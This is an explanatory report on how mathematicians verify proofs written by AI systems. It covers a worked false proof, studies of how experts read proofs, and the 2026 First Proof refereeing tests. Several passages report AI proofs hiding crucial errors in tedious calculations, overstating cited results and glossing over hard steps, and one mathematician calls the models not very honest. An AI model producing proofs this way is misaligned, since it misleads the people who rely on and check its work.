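# How mathematicians check proofs written by AI

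## What a proof is, and why a convincing one can be wrong

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true if certain assumptions are. Mathematicians accept a new result only when someone has proved it, and for most of the subject's history the only way to check a proof was for other mathematicians to read it. AI systems now also write many proofs of research-level statements. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems and listed 63% of the problems as fully solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. It describes this rate of repair as normal for frontier mathematics. Specialists do most of the work of finding such faults, and it is slow.

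### Terms

A theorem is a statement that has a proof. A lemma is a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one, and a conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but cannot yet prove. In a valid proof, every step follows from the assumptions, earlier steps or known results correctly used, and the last step is the statement to be proved. A plausible proof looks valid to a competent reader who has not checked every step. Finding many cases where a statement holds does not prove it, but a single counterexample, meaning a case that meets all the assumptions but not the conclusion, refutes it.

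Published proofs are less complete than the definition suggests. Authors skip steps that they expect their readers to fill in. A gap is a needed step that the proof doesn't justify, and the step may be true or false. How large a gap a reader should tolerate depends on what the proof is for, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two written policies that differ on this point. Under its policy for olympiad problems, a missing argument is a substantial fault if it is nontrivial and the result depends on it. A proof that fails under that policy could pass under the more lenient one for research problems, where a gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and sketches a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails. This holds even if filling in the details would take real work.

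Mathematical journals rely on referees to judge proofs. A referee is a specialist who reads the proof and writes a referee report, which lists errors and gaps and recommends that the journal accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. Some errors are repairable, meaning that a specialist could fix them without changing the proof's strategy. Refereeing matters even for celebrated work. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, the audience applauded and newspapers reported his success. A reviewer then found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to fix, as Live Science recounts in *'Proof by intimidation'*.

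The AI systems in this report are built on language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many add a harness, software that calls a model many times to draft, check and revise an answer. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks the logic of a proof written in a formal language.

### Four questions about a proof

"Is this proof any good?" covers several questions, and a proof can do well on one of them and badly on another.

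A proof must be valid. If a step fails and nobody can repair it, the text is not a proof, whatever its other merits.

A valid argument can also fail to prove the statement that was asked. It may prove something weaker, or rely on an extra assumption that the problem did not grant. A computer can check the proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's 372 problems came with a complete Lean certificate. As of October 10, however, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

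Novelty and credit are a separate matter. Mathematicians who build on earlier results must cite them, and the cited work must contain what they attribute to it. Bad attribution is partly discourteous, but it can also undermine a proof's validity. If a proof cites a theorem for more than the theorem establishes, the step that depends on it is unsupported.

The last question is whether a reader can understand the proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed this in Kevin Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on a chat server for Lean users. People who find a proof themselves try strategies, fail, and compare their ideas with the literature. Tao argued that some of what they learn shapes how they write, such as the order in which they introduce the parts of an argument. A machine-generated proof may be completely correct but show none of this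 learning.

A proof can be correct without citing its sources adequately. In October 2026, referees for First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, graded solutions on correctness, exposition and attribution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model answered seven of the ten problems correctly, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions.

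### A false proof, step by step

An example from first-year calculus shows how a proof can read well and be wrong. It concerns a function f and its derivative f′, the slope of f's graph at each point.

> Claim. Suppose that f is differentiable for all x > 0 and that f(x) tends to 0 as x grows. Then f′(x) tends to 0 as x grows.

This sounds right, since a graph that settles onto the horizontal axis ought to flatten out. There is also a short argument for it. It uses the mean value theorem, by which a differentiable function has, somewhere inside any interval, a slope equal to its average slope over that interval. (A car that covers 100 kilometers in an hour is at some moment traveling at exactly 100 kilometers an hour.)

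> Proof. For each whole number n ≥ 1, the mean value theorem gives a point cₙ between n and n + 1 with f′(cₙ) = f(n + 1) − f(n). As n grows, f(n + 1) and f(n) both tend to 0, so f′(cₙ) tends to 0. Since cₙ > n, the points cₙ grow without bound. Hence f′(x) tends to 0 as x grows.

A careful reader checks this proof line by line and finds that the first steps hold. The mean value theorem requires f to be continuous on the whole interval, including its endpoints, and the proof does not mention continuity. This gap is harmless because every differentiable function is continuous. The interval has length 1, so the average slope is f(n + 1) − f(n). The difference of two quantities that tend to 0 also tends to 0.

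The last sentence does not follow from the ones before it. For f′(x) to tend to 0, the slope must, for any chosen tolerance, say 0.01, stay within that tolerance of 0 at *every* x beyond some point. The proof bounds the slope at only one point cₙ in each interval, and the author cannot choose where that point lies. The proof would also need to show that the slope elsewhere in the interval stays close to the slope at cₙ. Nothing in the text justifies this, and the text alone is not enough to tell whether it is true.

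It is false. A function that defeats the argument has to oscillate faster and faster while its waves shrink, and Math Counterexamples, in *Differentiable functions converging to zero whose derivatives diverge (part1)*, works through one:

f(x) = sin(x²)/x

The sine of anything lies between −1 and 1, so f(x) is never further from 0 than 1/x, and f(x) tends to 0. The function is differentiable for all x > 0, so it meets both assumptions. Its derivative is

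f′(x) = 2cos(x²) − sin(x²)/x²

As x grows, the second term tends to 0, but the first keeps oscillating between 2 and −2. At the points x = √(nπ), sin(nπ) is 0 and cos(nπ) is (−1)ⁿ, so the slope is exactly 2(−1)ⁿ, which alternates between −2 and 2 as n increases. The derivative therefore has no limit, and the claim is false.

A numerical example shows the gap in the faulty proof. Between x = 100 and x = 101, x² rises from 10,000 to 10,201, so the graph goes through about 32 complete waves. On each wave, the slope runs from roughly 2 to roughly −2 and back. The mean value theorem guarantees a point in the interval where the slope equals f(101) − f(100), which is about 0.0006. Such points lie close to the crests and troughs, where any wave is nearly level, and the proof covers the slope only at those points.

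A proof of a false statement can be repaired by changing the statement, but not by adding detail. Suppose we add the assumption that f′(x) approaches some limit L. Then f′(cₙ) must also approach L, because the points cₙ grow without bound. Since f′(cₙ) tends to 0, L must be 0. The textbook *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* includes a slightly more general version of this theorem as an exercise, and the argument above, with its last line changed, is a valid proof of it.

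People easily confuse the two statements. In *Limit Theorem*, a Physics Forums thread, vincent_vega asked whether the original claim was a theorem. The first reply gave sin(x²)/x as a counterexample and added the weaker statement that is true. Another participant proposed using the mean value theorem anyway. When challenged, this participant said the argument assumed that f′(x) was defined as x went to infinity, and others objected that such an assumption has to be stated. A referee who made the same unstated assumption and checked only whether each step followed would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem.

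### Why style is a weaker sign in AI text

The false proof is worded like a correct one. It uses standard notation and applies a real theorem under the right conditions, and its one bad inference is its shortest sentence. As the philosopher De Toffoli (2024) writes in *Proofs for a Price*, "Proofs do not wear their correctness on their sleeve", and people can make mistakes when checking them.

Readers have always relied partly on appearances, because nobody can check every line of every proof. In a passage reproduced in *The mathematician and Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky on using automated proof assistants*, Voevodsky observed that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments they know to be correct. This habit had affected his own work. Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample to a result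 that Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov, and for years it was unclear who had made the mistake. Colleagues avoided the paper instead of settling the matter.

When the author was human, though, a well-written proof was fair evidence of a correct one. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would stress the wrong things. It takes years to learn to use a research field's vocabulary correctly over ten pages, and in that time a person also learns where errors are likely. Care with the routine parts suggested care with the hard ones. Even the existence of a written proof was some evidence that it was correct, since a mathematician who is stuck on a lemma doesn't usually write up a proof of it.

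Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Buzzard's thread that proofs by people are more reliable in practice than their texts suggest. Mathematicians can often supply the missing arguments, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

"But AI has broken that signal," Tao said. A language model learns the notation, terminology and cadence of proofs from its training text, and it can reproduce them whether or not a step is correct. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025), Riehl reported that the models she questioned gave clearly worded arguments that tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the edge of research. Every model's answer relied on the assumption that the theory of idempotents (operations that have the same effect done twice as once) works the same way in weak infinite-dimensional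 categories as in ordinary ones. Specialists know that it does not, but to a reader from a neighboring field, the right and wrong answers would have looked equally expert.

Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Scientific American in February 2026 that a model will produce a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it. So the existence of a purported proof has also lost most of its value as evidence.

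AI proofs also contain unfamiliar kinds of errors. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, another member of the team, said of them in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026): "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" People who use the terms correctly usually understand the ideas, so a referee who sees correct terminology stops testing for understanding. According to the same article, models cite a result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, contrasted them with students, who make errors without trying to. "The models are not very honest," he said. Whether or not the models intend this, their mistakes tend to be where a tired reader is least likely to look. Careful routine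 work can also mislead a reader. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that AI solutions often treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps.

All of this is testimony from experienced readers, mostly about models from 2025 and early 2026, and nobody quoted here measured how much less style reveals than it used to. The models have also become much better. In First Proof's October 2026 test, the best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, answered nine of ten problems correctly. A third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition, so at least some of its correct proofs were badly written. The quality of the writing is now a poor reason to accept or reject an AI proof.

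Mathematicians disagree about whether AI proofs should therefore face a stricter standard than human ones. Timothy Chow, a mathematician who took part in Buzzard's thread, at first objected to a double standard, arguing that an argument's origin should not matter if people have properly vetted it. He reconsidered because models could produce so much correct-sounding but incorrect mathematics, and conceded that a double standard might not be such a bad thing. The two positions are close, since a proof's origin does not affect whether it is valid but does affect how much a reader can reasonably take on trust before checking it, which is very little for an AI proof.

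## Studies of how mathematicians read and judge proofs

Researchers in mathematics education have watched mathematicians check proofs, recorded their eye movements and asked them about their habits. Nearly all of this work is about proofs written by people, and most of the proofs were short. It is still the best baseline for deciding how much to trust an expert's verdict on an AI proof.

A mathematician who checks a proof does some or all of the following:

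1. works out what type of proof it is, and whether its assumptions suit the theorem;
2. finds the main idea or the hardest step, and asks whether it could work;
3. goes through the text line by line, looking for the reason why each line follows from earlier ones;
4. settles doubts about a line by proving it, arguing for it informally or trying examples;
5. accepts some of it on trust, because of who wrote it or who has already read it.

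### Settling a doubtful step

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged number theory arguments. All eight did research and had refereed for journals, but none specialized in number theory. Weber told them that students had written the first four arguments, which were all attempted proofs of the same simple theorem. He said the other four were like those a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Only two participants had time to read all eight arguments.

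Seven of the eight mathematicians looked at an argument's structure before its details. One read that n² was odd, guessed that the author was treating odd and even numbers separately, and looked further down to check for the even case. Another rejected a proof at its second line because the student had assumed the conclusion.

Weber counted 225 occasions on which a participant read a claim that could be right or wrong. The participants accepted 122 of these claims without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They doubted the other 77 at first and then accepted them. They settled 15 of these doubts by constructing a small proof, 33 with an informal argument and 19 with examples. The other ten did not fit any category.

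Two participants took different approaches to the claim that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 is never a perfect square. One squared a general odd number and got (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which always leaves remainder 1. This proves the claim, because a number with remainder 3 is odd and could only be the square of an odd number. The other squared 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24, found only remainders of 0 and 1, and concluded that the same holds for all squares. His conclusion was correct, but he hadn't proved it because he had checked only five examples.

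On two occasions, a participant accepted a claim after checking a single example. One checked only that 3² + 1 is 10 before accepting that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even number a, which is also true. Weber suggests that participants may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs and not bothered to do it, or that they only wanted to be fairly confident before reading on, but he did not ask them which was the case.

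Examples can mislead, as one of the journal-style arguments shows. Weber wrote it himself and put a false step in it. It concerns primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, and the theorem is that there are infinitely many of them. In outline:

> Suppose the list of these primes is finite, and let a be their product plus 4. Then a leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Any number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. But no prime on the list divides a, because each one divides the product and none divides 4. This is a contradiction.

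The theorem is true, but the fourth sentence is false. When divided by 4, 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. The argument produces this counterexample if 5 is the only prime on the list, since a is then 5 + 4 = 9. With 5 and 13 on the list, a is 69, or 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3. Someone who tested the false sentence only on 5 would have accepted it. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument.

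### Where mathematicians agree

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, reused five of Weber's arguments in 2012 with 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England. The participants read each argument on a screen and judged it valid or invalid. The two groups of mathematicians gave these verdicts:

| Argument | Weber's eight: valid / invalid / no verdict | Inglis and Alcock's twelve: valid / invalid |
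|---|---|---|
| Student proof with muddled cases | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 12 |
| Student proof by contradiction | 7 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 5 |
| Student proof that skips the key fact | 2 / 5 / 1 | 5 / 7 |
| Student proof that assumes its conclusion | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 12 |
| Argument about primes with a false step | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 12 |

Three of these arguments contain outright mistakes. All 60 of the mathematicians' verdicts on them were "invalid". Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument about primes.

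The mathematicians disagreed about arguments that left something out. The theorem in the student proofs is that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. One student wrote n·n = 3x and immediately concluded that 3 divides n. This step omits a true claim that it needs, that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. All eight of Weber's participants noticed this gap. They had difficulty deciding whether a student could leave the claim out, because the exercise is trivial for anyone allowed to use it. One would not judge the proof without knowing what the course had covered.

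Inglis and Alcock also used a calculus argument, and their 12 mathematicians split evenly on whether it was valid. The theorem is that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant. The usual rule for integrating xᵏ fails at k = −1 because it would require dividing by zero, so the author applied the rule for other values of k and let k approach −1. The formula does approach ln(x). One mathematician objected that the author had not defined e or the logarithm, and another that the phrase "by the properties of e" skipped a lot of calculus. The author also assumed that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true here but needs an argument.

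Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to judge a purported proof from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and the mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that they had a different standard for what a proof may leave out, rather than that they had missed the problem.

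Mathematicians disagree about some kinds of proof more than others. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed on three of them, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples. They disagreed more about a computer-assisted proof, which 62% accepted, and a proof that relied on a picture, which 39% accepted. Opinions about a proof's other qualities vary more. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein found widespread disagreement about how beautiful, intricate, precise and useful a single proof was.

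Referees can therefore split over an AI proof, as they did in First Proof's tests, without either side having misread it. They may agree about what is missing but disagree about whether it matters. Written grading policies like the two described earlier can settle some of these cases in advance.

The perfect record on outright mistakes is weaker evidence of how well mathematicians find such mistakes in research proofs, because the arguments were a few lines long and used undergraduate mathematics. Weber's participants spent at most 20 minutes on any of them, while peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

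### Do mathematicians skim first?

Several of Weber's participants said that they read through a proof quickly for the general idea and then go back for the details. Inglis and Alcock checked this using cameras in the screen that recorded where their participants looked. Someone who skims a proof first should reach the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match this.

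Weber and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos replied in 2013 that a finer analysis of the same recordings did show skimming. Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming*, answered that this analysis depended on an invalid assumption. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* recorded mathematicians reading entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming, which counts against the explanation that the earlier proofs were too short to need an overview. The reader's purpose doesn't seem to explain the mismatch either. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between reading to check a proof and reading to understand it.

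Mathematicians may still look at structure first, as Weber observed. They can often tell the type of proof from its opening assumptions, without reading the rest. But the episode is a reason to be cautious about the many findings in this field that rest on what mathematicians say they do.

The recordings are more informative about the line-by-line stage. Mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof and students about 53 times, and most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines. In the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock marked the places where a line needed a reason that the author had not given. They counted how often a reader looked at a line, went back to the one before it and returned. Mathematicians made an average of 14.9 more of these return trips at the marked places than at the others, and students made 5.0 more. This pattern is what one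 would expect if mathematicians were looking for the missing reasons, although eye movements cannot show what a person is thinking.

Students also spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. The logic of a proof is mostly in the words between the formulas, such as "hence" and "it follows that".

### Accepting a proof without checking every line

In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine tenured mathematicians at a large American research university about how they read published work. All nine read proofs for ideas they could use in their own research. Six said they sometimes read to check whether a proof was correct, although some of them may have been thinking of refereeing. Two said they assume a published proof is probably correct.

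One of the nine mathematicians said that understanding a proof means seeing how each step follows from the last, but added, "I don't always do this, even when I referee." Because he doesn't have time, he asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would need to show, then finds the main idea and considers whether it will work. If it does, he expects the details to work as well.

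Mejia-Ramos and Weber followed up the interviews with a survey, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014). The 118 respondents, from top US mathematics departments, largely agreed with the interviewees. Neither study measured how many lines a referee checks in practice, and refereeing may be more thorough than other reading. Greiffenhagen, writing about peer review in *Social Studies of Science*, distinguishes reading to appraise a paper from reading for research, where mathematicians look for key passages that might help with their own work. Still, the interviews fit Voevodsky's remark that mathematicians rarely check technical arguments in detail.

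Reading for the main idea is more careful than it sounds, because checking a long proof line by line gives little assurance unless the reader is almost certain of each line. Weber and Mejia-Ramos describe a reader who attaches a probability to each step of a proof. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability that the whole proof is valid is the product of these numbers. A reader who is 99% sure of each of 200 steps should be only about 13% sure that all of them are right. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 82%.

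Yet mathematicians are much more confident than this in published theorems. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite two authors who estimated that half of published proofs contain logical errors, but who also argued that most published theorems are true. If these estimates are roughly right, most errors in published proofs must leave the theorem true. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that a sound method can still work despite mistakes in the details, and that mathematicians judge methods better than details. The mathematician William Thurston similarly wrote that mathematicians are not good at checking the formal correctness of proofs but are quite good at detecting potential weaknesses in them.

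This way of reading is useful for AI proofs because it directs attention to the hardest steps, which AI solutions often gloss over. Its weakness with these proofs is that it relies on an author with a good idea also getting the calculations more or less right. A referee who approves the main idea and trusts the rest would miss a mistake in a tedious calculation.

### Proof as a social process

A social process may explain why mathematics is as reliable as it is, even though individual readers check so selectively. The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that proofs gain acceptance through such a process, not through any single reading. Colleagues read a proof, discuss it and use it in their own work, and confidence grows if nothing goes wrong. According to Weber and Mejia-Ramos, they also argued that a long proof in a complex field has a real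 chance of containing claims that do not follow from earlier ones.

In an account that Weber reproduces, Thurston describes his training as a graduate student at Berkeley. He found that mathematicians in a field used certain results without proof, and that some of these had no known written source. He was suspicious at first, but when he asked people about such a result, they could explain it, prove it or send him to someone who could. Much of the knowledge was in people's heads, and the documents were secondary. Granville writes that written proofs usually reduce a new claim to results mathematicians have already accepted, rather than going back to the axioms.

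Some philosophers and mathematicians, including the mathematician Yuri Manin, have written that an argument becomes a proof through the social act of accepting it. The traditional reply is that an argument is a proof if someone could rewrite it as a formal deduction from the axioms without changing its substance, whether or not anybody believes it. The mathematician Keith Devlin argued that the two views are equivalent in practice, because a mathematician who finds an argument convincing is also judging that it could be written formally.

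Mathematicians' acceptance of a proof does not always match its validity. Voevodsky and Kapranov's false result, for instance, stayed in print for years alongside Simpson's counterexample. The social process is better understood as a way of finding errors than as what makes a proof valid, and it works only if people take part in it. An AI system can produce a proof that no one has discussed at a seminar or needs for their own work, and that proof has had none of the scrutiny that makes a well-used theorem trustworthy.

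### When the author is not a person

Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a mathematician's proof differently from a student's. They would let a mathematician leave out more, and four said they would more readily assume a dubious claim was wrong if a student had made it. One said that when something in a student's proof looks strange, he usually assumes it is nonsense, but in a mathematician's proof he tries to work out what the author meant. Another said he assumes a colleague's steps are probably correct and sees it as his own job to work hard until he can justify them.

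Some experimental evidence suggests that these habits affect verdicts. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* presented nine mathematicians with six arguments and varied whether the supposed author was a mathematician or an undergraduate. The mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author.

It is reasonable to give a colleague the benefit of the doubt, because a mathematician who writes "clearly" has usually seen why the step holds, and a reader who looks for the reason will probably find the same one. With an AI proof, the reader may be supplying a reason that was never there. The repaired proof may be valid, but the referee has then done part of the proving, and a verdict of "correct" overstates what the system achieved. A referee who instead read AI proofs as if students had written them, and dismissed every odd-looking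 step as nonsense, would reject some valid proofs, since the best systems now solve most of First Proof's problems.

How referees check a proof also depends on how well they know its field. One of Weber's participants, an analyst, said that he trusts his intuition in analysis, where he knows many examples and counterexamples, but has to check every step logically in fields he does not understand. Another said that he would probably just believe a proof in an unfamiliar field, at least if it was in print. That is sensible for a journal article that specialists have already refereed, but not for an AI proof that nobody has read.

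First Proof's blind refereeing of AI solutions is the closest thing to an experiment on such questions. No published study seems to have repeated the authorship experiment with AI by showing mathematicians the same argument under a person's name and under a model's. So nobody knows whether referees are too lenient or too harsh when they know that an AI wrote the proof.

Journals also assume that authors have checked their own work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that every publication system depends on authors doing this and answering for the result, so that the referee provides a second check. They ran groups of AI agents for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. If they submitted all of it now, the referee would often be the first person to check it. Some mathematicians refuse to do that first check.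 In a post shared as *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, one describes receiving a 12-page AI-generated proof and refusing to read it until the sender had it written in Lean.

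## Blind refereeing of AI proofs: the First Proof tests

First Proof tested AI systems on unpublished research problems in February, June and October 2026. Nobody formally graded the first round. For the other two, the organizers recruited about 30 specialists, who judged the solutions much as journal referees judge papers, without knowing which system had written them. The organizers changed the method between rounds, mostly to deal with problems the previous round had exposed.

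### February: ten problems and an open week

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. They had answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less. They had tried to keep the proofs off the internet, because current models search the literature so well that a test on published results cannot easily show whether a model solved a problem or found its solution. They posted the questions online on February 5 for anyone to try with any system. On February 13 they released their answers, which they had posted earlier in encrypted form.

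The precaution only partly worked. A proof nearly identical to the ninth answer already existed, according to Howlett's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026). Martin Hairer had also once put a sketch of the proof for the first question, which he set, on his website.

Abouzaid and colleagues did not consider the questions a benchmark, because there were too few of them and the group had no grading scheme. A question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so an expert has to read each answer rather than just compare it with the organizers' own. Mathematicians discussed the submissions on a message board instead of grading them.

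This did not settle every case. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check. Abouzaid's comments on the eighth question, which he set, suggest why. He had asked whether certain surfaces made of flat pieces can always be smoothed in a particular way. The two best answers from the organizers' own trials smoothed the surface near its corners and edges and then joined the local results. Abouzaid could tell in advance that the joining step had a gap, because the answers never discussed whether the local choices were compatible, but finding the exact error in one of them still took a careful reading. Unlike most readers of a new proof, he had set the question and had a valid proof of his own.

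It was also hard to tell how much of a solution an AI system had produced. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on February 14. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and they asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. In Howlett's article, Lauren Williams asked how anyone could separate the AI's contribution from the human one.

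One of OpenAI's proofs initially got a more favorable assessment than it deserved. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, announced that, based on feedback from experts, at least six solutions had a high chance of being correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes his list, which consists of problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. By February 20, in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the list had shrunk to five. The company had at first thought its proof for Problem 2 likely correct. After reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, it believed the proof was wrong. (The Sociable presents the list of six as the later one, but OpenAI's account and Howlett's report from February 14 both put it first.)

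Problem 2, which is easy to misread, asks whether a single function W can work for every member π of a large family. Paul Nelson, who set it, found that in some of the organizers' trials a model had built a different W for each π, which is a much easier task with a well-known solution. In its announcement, OpenAI does not identify the error in its own proof, or say how many experts it consulted or how closely they read, so the episode doesn't give an error rate for expert readers. It shows that a proof can pass a first expert reading and be found wrong within a week, once more specialists examine it with a correct solution beside them.

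### June: two or three referees for each solution

For the second round, the organizers set up a nonprofit foundation and ran the tests themselves. They accepted only systems that call publicly available models. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this rule excluded Google's mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

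The problems again came from mathematicians' unpublished work, this time with proofs of up to eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems except through a service that kept no data. Before the test, they wrote down what was new in their proof and how hard it had been to find. A referee checked each human solution.

The organizers also tried the candidate problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none of these models solved any of the ten problems chosen for the test. Contributors had prepared about 20 candidates, according to Gilbert in *First Proof, Second Proof*. The models struggled with one step of Gilbert's own problem, but AI was advancing so quickly in combinatorics that she expected it to manage the step soon. Her problem went into a separate set for the public to try. The June scores therefore come from problems that somewhat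 weaker systems had already failed to solve, and the scored systems might do better on an unfiltered sample of research lemmas.

Each system had 24 hours, one attempt at each problem and no human help. Three of the four were harnesses built by university teams: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University; the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); and Momus, from Princeton. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt asking for a complete and rigorous proof. The test produced 39 solutions rather than 40, because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6.

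Thirty referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5, three for each problem. The organizers gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system was which. Two or three referees read each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but had to reach their own judgments. They then recommended one of four verdicts, which Abouzaid and colleagues define in their June report roughly as follows:

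- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy is sound, but its execution has a flaw that would take significant work to fix.
- *Reject*: it is not clear that anyone could rescue the strategy.

The first two verdicts counted as passes, so the boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees asked where to draw it, the editors told them to imagine giving the error to a mathematician who knows the field. The solution needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust that person's correction without seeing it, and major revisions otherwise.

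By this standard, a solution can fail even if its errors are repairable. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10 took a correct approach, but it did not pass, and one referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to fix it. The standard is also based on what a specialist could repair, so a solution may pass with an error that the system that wrote it could not have fixed.

The editors added that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution should get "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations. "Minor revisions" could therefore mean that a proof had a small mathematical error, or that it was correct but used other people's work without credit.

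The editors combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict for each solution. They judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. The 17 solutions in the first two groups counted as passes and covered seven of the ten problems.

| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
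| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both relied mainly on the model underlying ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil got one more pass than that model did on its own, but cost 27 times as much. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the model alone and got no more passes. Momus used a Gemini model, and its team reported that timeouts had corrupted at least four of its calls, so its score may understate its ability.

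A system could pass without answering the whole question. Problem 3 concerns a weighted sum of random variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It asks for which values of p the sum is always at least p with probability at least p. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for some other fractions. That leaves most values below 1/3 undecided. The human solution is also partial, since it proves the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Its authors suspect that covering everything up to 1/3 may be about as hard as fully proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. All three referees recommended minor revisions for ProofCouncil's solution because its mathematics was correct and partly new. That verdict is sensible for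 research, but it means Problem 3 was counted as "solved" in a looser sense than the other problems.

### How far the June referees agreed

The editors' verdicts hide what individual referees thought. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, tabulate 100 recommendations from the June round. For 30 of the 39 solutions, every referee chose the same one of the four verdicts. (The prose of the June report describes the referees of two more solutions as unanimous.)

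The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7 was the only solution whose referees disagreed on whether it passed. Two recommended minor revisions (a pass) and one recommended major revisions (a fail). The argument was correct, but it was far too long and repeatedly used "admissible" without defining it. The editors decided on minor revisions.

This is a high level of agreement, although some of the decisions were easy. Two of Momus's solutions were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer, and others included statements that they were incomplete. The referees also worked in the same building and could talk to one another, so their recommendations were not fully independent.

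The referees agreed less about whether a passing solution contained a mathematical error. The table separates minor revisions that concern only citations from those that correct the mathematics. In 8 of the 17 solutions that passed, at least one referee reported an error or gap that the author would have to correct, and at least one other referee did not. Both referees of another solution reported such a problem, and no referee reported one in the remaining eight.

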